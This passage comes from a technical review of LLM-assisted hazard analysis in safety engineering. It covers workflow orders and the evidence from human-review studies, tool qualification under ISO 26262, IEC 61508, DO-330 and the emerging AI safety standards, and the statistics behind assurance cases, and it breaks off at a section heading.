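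That is a drop of 17 percentage points, but Siddique states that the inputs behind it are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The fraction for attention matters most and is the least certain. The calculation assumes that an engineer who spends 30% of the effort on searching finds 30% as much. If engineers tend to find the easier hazards first, they would find more than that.

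*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) reaches a much more favourable result by assuming that the AI does not affect the person. Together they miss a hazard only if both overlook it. If the person finds 80% of hazards and the AI 60%, and their errors are independent, they miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% and find 92%. This is Siddique's formula with r = 1. Whether review helps or harms therefore depends largely on r, which neither paper measured.

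### Four orders of work, recalculated

Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work:

- **AI first.** The AI writes a draft and the engineer reviews it. Siddique considers this the usual arrangement.
- **Independent analysis.** The engineers and the AI work separately, and a lead analyst merges their lists.
- **AI for paperwork only.** The engineers do all the safety reasoning, and the AI handles formatting, templates and cross-references.
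- **Person first.** The engineer completes an analysis, then asks the AI to look for gaps.

The published scores are 0.68, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.85 for one engineer working without AI, but several of these comparisons are not valid.

The break-even point is wrong. Siddique writes that AI-first review matches the unaided engineer once the AI finds 0.74 of the hazards. Solving the formula for A gives a higher figure:

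A = H × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − r × H) = 0.85 × 0.90 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 0.84

An AI that found 0.74 would bring the total to only 0.76. The correction strengthens Siddique's warning, because AI-first review does as well as the engineer working alone only if the AI is nearly as good as the engineer.

The score for independent analysis is also misleading, because it compares three engineers and the AI with one engineer alone. With one engineer and the AI, the same formula gives 0.84, slightly below the baseline. This can't be right, because merging a second list with the engineer's own cannot remove hazards. The formula assumes that everyone misses the same 12% of the hazards, but it does not count these among the 15% that the engineer misses alone. Correcting for this gives about 0.87 for one engineer and the AI, two points above the baseline. Three engineers without the AI would reach 0.88, so nearly all of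 the published gain comes from the extra engineers.

Finally, only AI-first review has the 40% time cut in its score. Siddique's own definitions apply time pressure to independent and person-first work as well, though usually less of it. The printed formulas give these results for one engineer under equal conditions:

| Order of work | Published | Full time | 40% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
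| Independent analysis | 0.88 (three engineers) | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| AI for paperwork only | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Person first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The last column assumes, as Siddique does, that an engineer with 40% less time finds 40% fewer hazards. This probably overstates the loss, but a company that adopts the person-first order and still cuts the schedule cannot expect the published benefit.

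It still holds that if reviewers mostly stop searching, the final analysis will be little better than the AI's draft, so a draft much weaker than the engineer's own work will lower the quality. An engineer who works first, with enough time, avoids that risk. But the estimated size of the loss is not supported, and AI-first review might even improve the analysis. With the same values for the AI and the engineer, it does better than the engineer alone once r exceeds about 0.67. Siddique's call to qualify the workflow as well as the tool seems reasonable, but the model can't yet show which workflow is best.

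### What studies of human review have measured

No controlled experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared practising safety engineers' hazard analyses with and without an AI draft. Studies with safety experts have had no group working without AI, and the controlled experiments come from neighbouring fields.

*Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025) reports the most favourable result for expert review. The study tested ChatGPT on four machines: a motorised gate, an autonomous transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a rotary printing press. After expert review, the required performance levels (PLr) agreed completely with published reference ratings. But the experts could see those ratings, which reviewers in a real project would not have, and the procedure was to repeat the prompts until the output matched, so full agreement was certain.

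After ChatGPT's first answers, the experts had it reassess the risks with safeguards in place. Three ratings changed, all from d to c. The change was correct for the gate but wrong for the transport vehicle and one of the press's safety functions, both of which ChatGPT had rated correctly at first. An expert without the reference would have seen three similar reductions and had to work out that two were mistakes.

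The study provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT misses hazards, because the prompts named the main ones. The gate prompt mentioned crushing and shearing, and the press prompt described all three safety functions in the reference. Iyenghar estimated that ChatGPT cut the analysis time for the gate from an hour to 30 minutes, but no separate group did the analysis without it. The experts who rated the accuracy at 4.7 out of 5 were Iyenghar's colleagues. The study's title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues, and reviewers who know the answers can easily give such cues.

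Qi and colleagues compared three ways of using ChatGPT for STPA:

| Collaboration | Unsafe control actions found | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| One request for the whole analysis | Some new ones, but not all of the published ones | Low |
| One request per step, without review | All of the published ones and some new ones | Medium |
| One request per step, with expert review each time | The most | High |

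This study is decent evidence that step-by-step review improves ChatGPT's analysis, but weak evidence that experts do better with ChatGPT than without it. It compared the results with analyses that other experts had published earlier, and no team worked for the same number of hours without ChatGPT. ChatGPT also went first within each step, so the study did not test whether an engineer should start alone. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two systems and one version of ChatGPT, and they plan randomised trials.

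Siddique also cites an early field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants. On tasks beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it did worse by 19 percentage points than those who did not. This shows that AI help can make professionals perform worse, at least with the models of that time. Siddique treats it as direct evidence that the order of work matters, but the experiment compared kinds of task and did not test whether the consultants should have worked first.

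### Does it matter who goes first?

In a medical trial, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026) assigned 70 doctors to see a GPT-4-based system's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Both groups then received a comparison of the two opinions. Doctors scored 75% unaided, 85% when they saw the AI's diagnosis first and 82% when they gave their own first.

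The difference of three points was not statistically significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points or more. The AI-first group did better by 8.9 points on the final diagnosis and the next steps. This counts against a rule that people should always go first.

But the AI alone scored at least 87%, well above the unaided doctors. Siddique's model also favours AI-first work in that situation, since the break-even point is about 0.73 if H is 0.75 and r is 0.10. The trial therefore does not show what happens when the AI is weaker than the expert, which is the case that worries Siddique. The doctors also answered set questions about written cases, while a hazard analysis is an open-ended list.

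When the doctor went first, the AI was more likely to repeat the doctor's diagnoses. In a sample of 29 cases per group, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them first, and 3% of the time when it had not. Siddique calls this "reverse anchoring" and assumes a value of 0.30 for it. A safety team can avoid it by giving the AI only the system description and merging its list with the engineer's afterwards.

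Help from an AI also made some answers worse. When the AI went second, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases but fell in 12. A safety team therefore has reason to keep the engineer's original ratings and review every one that changes after the AI's advice.

Two software engineering studies are more relevant to searching for problems. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), novices inspected requirements for "smells", or signs of poor wording. With ChatGPT, they detected smells less accurately but were no worse at judging the severity of those they detected. They also learned less if they used ChatGPT for their first inspection. The detection and severity results are consistent with AI support interfering mainly with the search, though experienced engineers may react differently.

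*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in industrial code review. Reviewers who saw AI-generated fixes spent 5.5% longer looking at the code, and engineers' feedback suggested that they felt obliged to check the fixes. When the developers hid the fixes from reviewers by default, the delay disappeared. This supports Siddique's point that AI output attracts attention, but a 5.5% increase is much smaller than 70% of all effort. The time figures also do not show whether the reviewers missed more defects.

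### An experiment with safety engineers

Researchers can measure the missing quantity, r. They could take a completed but unpublished project with, say, 40 known hazards and run an AI tool on its original description. Suppose the tool's draft contains 26 of the hazards and omits 14. Using a real tool's omissions matters because hazards that researchers removed at random might be easier to find than those an AI overlooks.

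Practising engineers would work in one of three groups with the same total hours. One group would have no AI, another would start from the draft, and the third would finish their own list before seeing it. The main result would be how many of the 14 omitted hazards each group finds:

r = share found by the group that starts from the draft ÷ share found by the group with no AI

If the unaided engineers find 11 of the 14 hazards the AI missed and those who start from the AI's draft find 4, r is 4/11, or 0.36. The total each group finds also matters. If the unaided engineers find 34 of the 40 hazards, the draft group must find 8 of the 14 to match them, even if it keeps all 26 that the AI listed.

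A few additions would separate Siddique's mechanisms:

- **Framing:** Some engineers read the draft, then get a separate period only for searching, as long as the unaided group's. Any remaining shortfall is not due to time spent on checking.
- **Attention:** Screen recordings show how long engineers spend on the draft's entries and how long they search for others. The unaided group's timestamps show how many hazards a given amount of searching usually produces.
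- **Confidence:** Engineers privately note every possible hazard as they think of it. Researchers then compare how often they keep real hazards that the draft lists with how often they keep real ones that it omits.
- **Time:** Half of each group gets 40% less time, which also tests whether they really find 40% fewer hazards.

Researchers can measure reverse anchoring without participants by running the AI with and without an engineer's list and counting the new hazards. They should also count the real hazards that the AI proposes and engineers reject. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) warn about both over-reliance on LLM tools in safety engineering and unwarranted rejection of them. Siddique assumes that engineers accept 70% of the AI's new findings.

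Similar experiments exist in other fields. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) had 29 practitioners carry out 72 code reviews, with or without an automatically generated review, and measured the bugs they found, their time and their confidence. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of security testing, paired 40 participants by experience and randomly assigned one of each pair to use an LLM. It also set fixed criteria for counting two findings as distinct. A hazard study needs such criteria too, and its judges should not know which group produced each list of hazards.

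The number of engineers needed depends on the size of the effect. If individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 20 engineers per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 13 points, so a study of that size could confirm or refute Siddique's 17-point loss. Detecting a three-point difference, like the one between the two groups of doctors, would take nearly 400 engineers per group.

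## Can such a tool be qualified under existing safety standards?

Engineers relied on fallible software tools long before LLMs. A compiler can mistranslate correct source code, and a test program can pass a faulty controller. Under safety standards, engineers assess what harm a tool's mistakes could do and how likely someone is to notice them. Both assessments determine how much evidence they need about the tool itself.

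### How the standards classify tools

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, sorts development tools by their effect on the program that runs in the finished product. The 2010 edition has three classes:

- T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can contribute to that program.
- T2 tools support testing or verification, so they can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one.
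- T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the program directly or indirectly. Engineers need evidence that a T3 tool meets its specification.

This scheme fits hazard analysis poorly. The standard's examples of T1 include requirements tools that generate no code, which would put an LLM that drafts a HARA in the least demanding class. Yet if the LLM omits a hazard, the finished program may lack a safety function. An assessor could reasonably argue that the LLM belongs in T3 because its draft contributes indirectly to the program.

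In aviation, DO-330 defines five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (strictest) to TQL-5. Its companion for airborne software, DO-178C, requires qualification only if a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. The level depends on how critical the software is and whether the tool could insert an error or only miss one. For the most critical software, a code generator with unverified output needs TQL-1, while a tool that only checks test results may need TQL-5. An LLM that drafts an aircraft hazard analysis falls outside the main subject of both documents, which is software. Aircraft hazard analysis has its own guidance, ARP4761A.

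ISO 26262 suits the problem best, because Part 8 is about errors in the car and not only in its code. Semiconductor Engineering describes the aim as a development flow in which engineers are highly confident that their tools neither introduce errors nor fail to detect them. Engineers give each tool two ratings, which Analog Devices summarises. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could not introduce or miss an error in the product, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if engineers have high confidence that they would prevent or detect the malfunction, TD2 for medium confidence, and TD3 otherwise. Together these give the tool confidence level (TCL):

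| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The lowest number, TCL1, means the most confidence, and tools at that level need no qualification. Engineers have to qualify TCL2 and TCL3 tools before using them.

The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018. ISO closed the comment period on a second working draft of the new Part 8 on 3 March 2026, and the consultancy Omnex (2026) expects the third edition in the second quarter of 2028. According to ISO, a working draft of another part exempts systems already under development when the new edition appears. A project that starts now will therefore probably use the 2018 edition.

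### Classifying an LLM that drafts a HARA

If a carmaker wants an LLM to produce a HARA from the description of an electric drive, its engineers first have to define this use precisely, because Siemens points out that the confidence level depends on both the tool and how they use it. The same LLM would get a different level if it only corrected the spelling in a finished report.

The tool is clearly TI2, because the finished car could lack a safeguard if the LLM leaves out the hazard of unrequested drive torque or wrongly rates it QM.

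Detection is harder to rate because it depends on the kind of error and on how the engineers work. These are plausible ratings:

| Error in the draft | What could catch it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The ASIL does not follow from the three classes | A lookup table in ordinary code | TD1 |
| The controllability class is too low | An engineer who rates the event before seeing the tool's rating | TD2 |
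| A hazard is missing | An engineer who reviews the draft | TD3 |
| A hazard is missing | A team that makes its own list first | TD1 or TD2 |

The carmaker could argue for TD1 throughout, because ISO 26262 already requires engineers to verify that a HARA is complete and people from outside the responsible department to review it. These are real safeguards, but the reviewers usually start from the finished table. Nobody has measured how much the competence shadow weakens their search for missing hazards, so the carmaker would have no good evidence for rating the detection of such hazards as TD1.

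The cautious rating is TD3, and the error that is hardest to detect determines the level for the whole task. An LLM that writes the first draft of a HARA is therefore TCL3. The carmaker could lower this level by splitting the task. An LLM that only proposes severity ratings for the engineers' own list of hazards would need a separate classification, which would not have to account for missing hazards.

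ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a TCL3 tool. It recommends all of them, but some more strongly than others, depending on the ASIL:

| Method | ASIL A and B | ASIL C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | highly recommended | recommended |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | highly recommended | recommended |
| Validation of the tool | recommended | highly recommended |
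| Development in accordance with a safety standard | recommended | highly recommended |

The relevant ASIL is the highest one among the safety requirements that a tool error could violate. This is circular for a HARA tool, because the tool helps to determine the ASIL. If the tool wrongly rated everything QM, it would seem to need hardly any qualification. The carmaker can avoid the problem by assuming ASIL D from the start, in which case the favoured qualification methods are validating the tool and developing it to a safety standard.

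### Where the four methods strain

Increased confidence from use requires a documented record of the tool doing the same job well. The record applies only to the version that produced it, and providers replace their models often. A company can fix the version by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, but it then misses later improvements. Recording the failures is harder. A compiler's mistake often makes the program misbehave in a test, but an omitted hazard rarely shows up that way, so several years without complaints would be weak evidence.

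Evaluating the development process works for the parts that the tool's supplier wrote, such as the prompts and the code that checks the output, but the supplier usually cannot show how another company trained the underlying model. Automotive SPICE, a scheme for assessing carmakers' suppliers, has an extension for machine learning. But an assessor can only check a model against requirements that someone has set, and the developer of a general-purpose LLM did not train it to meet requirements for a HARA.

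Validation is the most promising method because it tests the tool on its actual task. However, it needs a specification of correct behaviour, and some tasks have a more complete one than others. The risk graph in ISO 13849-1 gives the correct PLr once someone has chosen its three parameters, but nobody can write down a complete list of hazards in advance.

A company could instead set a statistical target, such as missing fewer than 1% of the known hazards in its unpublished past projects. To show with 95% confidence that the tool meets this target, the company would need it to find all of about 300 hazards. At 20 hazards per machine, that takes 15 past projects, and the company would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent and that the past projects resemble the new one.

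Qualification is also harder because the tool's output can vary between runs. If the tool lists a certain hazard in nine runs out of ten, the hazard will probably appear in the validation test, but it could still be missing from the run that the project uses. The company should therefore validate a fixed procedure, such as merging the lists from five runs, and follow the same procedure in the project. Turning off the model's randomness would make the output more repeatable, but a tool that missed a hazard once would then tend to miss it in every run.

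Engineers cannot develop the LLM itself in accordance with a safety standard. ISO 26262 states that no safety standard fully applies even to ordinary software tools, and it lets engineers select the relevant requirements. They can do this for the lookup table and other code around the model, but they cannot trace a requirement such as "find every hazard from unwanted torque" to particular weights in a neural network.

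Buying a certified tool would not be enough to qualify it. Roberto Bagnara of the University of Parma and the software company BUGSENG argues in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* that the final responsibility lies with the user, because qualification applies to a specific use. He calls boasts about certified tools a "pure and simple marketing hoax". That seems too harsh if the certificate comes with test results that the user can check and reuse, but tests on car hazards would be weak evidence that the tool can analyse a chemical plant.

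### The standards written for AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, covers both AI inside safety functions and AI that engineers use to develop them. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. It states that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

TR 5469 proposes an example scheme that classifies each use of AI in two ways, one of which is the usage level, or the AI's role. Level A is for AI inside the safety-related system, and level B is for AI that engineers use only during development, such as an offline support tool. Level B1 applies if "automated decision-making of the function" is possible, and B2 applies if it is not. The wording leaves some doubt about where a HARA assistant belongs, but B2 seems closest if engineers decide what to do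 with each row.

The technology class describes how well engineers can show that the AI has the properties they need for safety. The text that the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted without changes describes three classes:

- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are enough.
- **Class II:** existing standards cover only part of the problem, but engineers can add suitable requirements and tests.
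- **Class III:** nobody knows a set of properties and methods that would reduce the risk enough.

It describes deep-learning models as more likely to belong in Class II or III. The scheme offers no known solution for Class III AI, either at level B2 or when the AI makes decisions inside the product, so keeping the AI offline does not solve the problem by itself.

An LLM's class probably depends on the task. If it only extracts the three PLr choices from a description, engineers can specify and test the expected answers, so there is a good case for Class II. Open-ended hazard identification looks closer to Class III because engineers have no accepted way to show that the list of hazards is complete. TR 5469 does not classify these tasks.

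IEC 61508 recognises three steps for reducing risk: make the design inherently safe, add guards and protective devices, and inform the users. TR 5469 covers AI only in connection with the second step, which leaves another gap for hazard analysis. A hazard analysis should guide all three steps, because engineers who learn that a robot arm could crush a hand may choose a weaker arm before they consider adding a sensor. TR 5469's table on support tools covers software for building AI, such as TensorFlow, not AI that helps with a safety analysis.

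ISO and IEC are developing requirements in a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the scope of Part 1 includes AI used to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions". Verification was not in the scope of TR 5469, and it seems to include an LLM that checks requirements or tests. Engineers are to use the specification together with the functional safety standard for their industry. Part 2 will provide guidance. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists for the series.

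TS 22440 was still a draft in June 2026, according to slides from ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, had closed on 11 April. ELISA also lists an annex on classifying and qualifying AI tools. This is Annex C of Part 1, "AI-based Software Tools". Siddique criticises its approach, which is to classify each output as correct or incorrect and then assess whether people can catch the errors. If that description is right, the annex should help more with wrong ratings than with missing hazards, though the text could still change before publication.

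### Positions in aviation and nuclear safety

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposes a risk-based test of whether an approved organisation has to qualify an AI-based tool. Under this test, qualification may be unnecessary if people fully and independently verify the tool's output. If the organisation relies on unverified output in a safety-related activity, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

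This is close to the rule in DO-178C, but EASA applies it to AI-based tools in general, which would include those that draft hazard analyses. The paper presents EASA's approach for discussion, not as a binding rule. Its guidance on human oversight also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, so a signature on an AI's draft would hardly count as full verification.

EASA's work on AI is still in progress. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of agency slides presented by Waller, lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate area of work from rulemaking on AI trustworthiness. EASA took comments until 12 August 2026 on a new issue of its main guidance paper, which adds techniques such as symbolic AI. ELISA reports that the aviation industry planned to publish its own AI standard, ED-324/ARP6983, at the end of 2026.

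In nuclear safety, *From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025) tested an LLM, Claude Opus 4.1, on a method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed for human reliability analysis. The model wrote two accident scenarios involving a ruptured steam generator tube, then analysed how the operators might fail. Two experts in the method reviewed the analysis.

The experts found the technical content largely plausible, but the model had not followed the method. It left out the operational narrative, the timeline and the task analysis. It listed cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as separate human failure events, although analysts commonly treat them as one because each action affects the other. It also rated some influences on performance as positive, although the NRC's method has no positive ratings. Hildebrandt and Arigi concluded that such an analysis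 would be unsuitable for regulatory submissions, though this is their judgement and not an NRC ruling.

The test may understate what a well-designed tool could do, because the model received no plant documents. The missing steps are also the easiest problem to fix. A developer could put the method's instructions in the prompt, as the machinery study did with ISO 13849-1, and have a program check that every step is present. Those steps could also be a partial specification for validating the tool, but checking for them would not show whether the timeline was right for a particular plant.

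The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation hosts a general report on AI assurance. The report covers indeterminate behaviour and the control of updates, which are two of the main obstacles to qualifying an LLM for safety analysis.

### Qualify the tool, the workflow or neither?

Siddique argues that qualifying the tool is not enough. Current definitions do not count a plausible but incomplete hazard list as a malfunction. Two FMEA tables can also look identical even if engineers thought hard about one and only edited the other. Siddique therefore wants assessors to evaluate how people and the AI worked together, including whether people or the AI went first and which claims came from the AI.

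Part of this criticism seems unfair to ISO 26262. Its detection rating already covers the measures around a tool, so engineers don't classify the software in isolation. But the rating lacks a way to account for a tool that makes its own errors harder to detect. An AI's draft may make a reviewer less likely to think of other hazards, whereas a compiler's output does not usually make a test bench less sensitive. The carmaker could allow for this by measuring how many omitted hazards its reviewers find when they start from the draft, and basing the detection rating on the result.

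Some practitioners already combine the two approaches. The consultancy LHP treats the whole AI workflow as the tool and gives it a TCL. Depending on the ASIL and the stage of development, its recommendations range from keeping a record of how the AI produced the work to not using AI until the engineers have completed the qualification for TCL3.

The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy similarly recommends building a wider system around a generative AI tool to compensate for its failures. It warns that this may take as much work as developing custom software, which would weaken the business case for a tool meant to save time.

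Thomas and Wagner classify uses of LLMs by the model's autonomy, its impact and how observable its output is. Impact and observability correspond roughly to the two ratings in ISO 26262. Autonomy is a useful addition, because an LLM that changes a requirements database by itself gives an engineer fewer chances to notice a mistake than one that suggests a single row.

The remaining option is to leave the tool unqualified and verify everything it produces, which EASA's position would allow. This avoids requalifying the tool whenever the model changes, and it works well if checking an output is much easier than producing it. A program can instantly recompute an ASIL, and it can check every cut set against a trusted reference tree, if one exists. The rules in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* also point towards outside verification. They require the AI to state that a domain expert should review its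 analysis for compliance with the relevant standard, though this does not ensure that anyone carries out the review.

Fully verifying a list of hazards includes finding any that are missing. The most convincing independent check is a second analysis by people who have not seen the AI's draft. A company that does this saves little of its engineers' time, although the draft may still include hazards they missed.

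The company could get the same benefit more simply by having the engineers finish their own analysis before asking the LLM for additions. If the LLM then misses a hazard, the analysis is no worse, so there is a reasonable case for rating the tool TI1, which means TCL1 and no qualification. The engineers would have to search as thoroughly as they would without the tool and reject any suggestion that deletes a hazard or lowers a rating. If managers shorten the first analysis because the LLM will look for gaps afterwards, the company is relying on the LLM to find hazards, and the tool is TI2 again.

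## What evidence would justify relying on an AI-assisted analysis?

Whether or not a company qualifies its tool, someone still has to decide whether a particular analysis is good enough to design from. That person is often an assessor who works for the company or an independent body and had no part in the analysis. An assurance case is a common way to give the assessor the reasons for relying on the analysis.

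*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is concrete facts such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The top claim usually rests on several sub-claims. A certification authority accepts the case if it finds no major flaws in the reasoning or weaknesses in the evidence. Checking this can be slow, since the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 documents.

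A defeater is a reason why a claim might fail. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) gives the example of a claim that a small drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission. The defeater is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate. Engineers call this an undercutting defeater, because the battery may well be full but the reading is no longer good evidence of it. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, for instance that a strong headwind will drain the battery halfway through the mission.

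Many doubts about AI-assisted hazard analysis are undercutting, meaning they weaken the evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, if reviewers approve a hazard list after starting from the AI's draft, the list may still be complete, but their approval is weak evidence that it is.

### A case for one robot cell

Suppose a company builds a cell in which a robot arm stacks boxes on pallets. An LLM drafts the hazard analysis, two engineers who have not seen the draft write their own, and a lead engineer merges the two. The top claim is that the merged analysis is a sound basis for the cell's safety requirements. It could rest on five sub-claims:

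| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The description matches the real cell and how people use it | Approved drawings and a site visit with operators, maintenance staff and cleaners | Someone uses the cell in a way that nobody mentioned |
| No serious hazard that competent engineers would find is missing | The engineers' separate list, and the tool's miss rate on past projects | The engineers and the model overlook the same hazards |
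| No risk rating is too low | Ratings that the engineers made before seeing the tool's | Both assume that anyone near the arm can step away |
| The requirements, if met, control every listed hazard | A review of each hazard's requirements, and tests with injected faults | Two safeguards depend on the same sensor |
| The team followed the process that the company had tested | Records of the model version, the order of work and the hours spent | Managers cut the engineers' time once the draft existed |

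The company has to answer each defeater or accept the doubt that remains. To answer the first, it could search the cell's door log for entries that the description does not explain. If the team found that a cleaner comes in at night, it could add the hazard of the arm restarting with a person inside.

All five sub-claims have to be true. If the assessor is 95% confident in each and the doubts do not overlap, confidence in the top claim is only 75%, so extra evidence for the strongest sub-claim helps very little. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is insufficient for assurance. That holds here, because no test of the model on other projects could reveal that this description leaves out the cleaner.

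An assessor can also check whether the evidence is spread evenly across the requirements. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues) did this for the document in which OpenAI describes GPT-5's risks and safeguards. Two annotators collected 74 claims and worked back from each to the requirement it seemed meant to satisfy, and a third expert helped them agree on a final list of 22 requirements. The researchers then used diagrams that link a claim to the facts behind it and the reason those facts support it. The requirement on biological and chemical risks had 29 supporting claims, while the requirement that GPT-5 be fair had one. Another requirement amounted to a promise of future research, with nothing to measure.

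The number of claims is a poor measure of strength, since one good test can outweigh 29 weak statements. But the method is useful for finding gaps. For the robot cell, it might find a dozen documents about ratings and none about who enters the cell.

### What error-free cases can show

The tool's record on past projects is the evidence that lends itself best to statistics. If its true error rate is p, the chance that it handles n independent cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

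(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Independent cases without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| about 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single error raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the company would need about 470 cases to keep it below 1%. Even a tool with a 1% chance of missing each hazard has a 33% chance of missing at least one of 40 in a project. At 0.1% per hazard, that chance falls to 4%, but showing such a low rate would take about 3,000 suitable cases with no errors, and few companies have that many.

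Cases are also rarely independent. If 300 hazards come from 15 machines, the tool has been tested on only 15 descriptions, perhaps all written by the same few engineers. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases per machine and ρ is the correlation between cases from the same machine. With 20 hazards per machine and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so the 300 cases count as about 63 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to nearly 5%.

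The calculation needs a count of errors, and counting missed hazards requires a trusted reference analysis. That reference can also be incomplete. If a machine has 40 hazards, the reference lists 36, and the tool finds exactly those 36, the measured miss rate is zero but the real one is 10%. Repeating the test on more machines would not reveal this error if the tool and the experts who wrote the reference always overlook the same kind of hazard.

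A comparison with current practice is more achievable. Graydon and Lehman (2025) argue in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, a set of NASA slides, that a method has to be at least as effective as the relevant alternatives. They were discussing assurance arguments, but the standard also suits hazard analysis. If a company's engineers normally miss 8% of the hazards that later come to light, an AI-assisted process that misses fewer than 8% is an improvement, even if it misses more than 0.1%.

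### From a test set to a new project

A company without enough past projects may want to cite a public benchmark instead. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analyses how benchmarks can mislead people who use them to make decisions. Its method, BenchRisk, is much like an FMEA of the benchmark itself. The paper lists 57 failure modes, compiled from 26 popular LLM benchmarks, and 196 measures that reduce them.

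Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. For example, if developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, they can tune a model to it. McGregor and colleagues give this a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts such runs, which they estimate cuts the likelihood by 70%. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate scores the difference, 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and scores 0 for this failure mode.

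The points add up to separate scores for comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. All 26 benchmarks had significant risks in at least one of these. The scores are rough because they rest on expert estimates. When five of the researchers separately rated one benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 measures. BenchRisk is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a ranking. SAFARI, for instance, has a longevity problem because its cases and labels are public, and a comprehensiveness problem because it covers only one malfunction.

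*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the benchmark score with an estimate of reliability, defined as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure. This probability depends on the operational profile, the mix of tasks that users will give the model.

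A hypothetical tool shows how much the mix matters. It misses 1% of mechanical hazards and 10% of hazards that arise from human behaviour:

| | Test set | New project |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mechanical hazards | 90% | 50% |
| Overall miss rate | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Chance of finding all of 20 hazards | 68% | 32% |

The tool is equally good in both columns, but an assessor who relied on the test set would greatly overestimate its chance of finding everything in the new project.

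Their method also lets related tasks inform each other. Good results on Python code raise the estimate for C++ somewhat, but results on legal questions don't affect either. And it takes account of assessors who start with different expectations. One assessor might expect an error rate of 1% and another 20%, each giving that expectation the weight of 10 test cases. A simple Bayesian estimate is then:

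estimate = (10 × expected rate + errors found) ÷ (10 + number of cases)

After 100 error-free cases, the first assessor estimates 0.09% and the second 1.8%. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would use one starting point, whereas the imprecise approach gives the whole range. Reporting the range seems more honest for a new tool, since nobody has a well-founded starting point.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues demonstrated the method on existing benchmark datasets. It assumes that tasks are independent and that each begins in a fresh session. They warn that this assumption fails when a model works through a long task using memory or tools. An STPA is such a task, because the unsafe control actions build on the hazards from the previous step. The method therefore suits single ratings better than whole analyses.

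Evidence about one model version may not carry over to the next, even if the next is more capable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on two benchmarks for AI agents and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of its 12 measures is the consistency of outcomes over repeated runs, which is (2p − 1)² for a task that succeeds in a share p of the runs. A tool that finds a hazard in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64, but one that misses it every time scores 1, the maximum, so consistency is useful only alongside a low miss rate. The paper leaves safety violations out of its overall average because a catastrophe in 1% of runs would hardly lower it.

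### LLMs that write the argument

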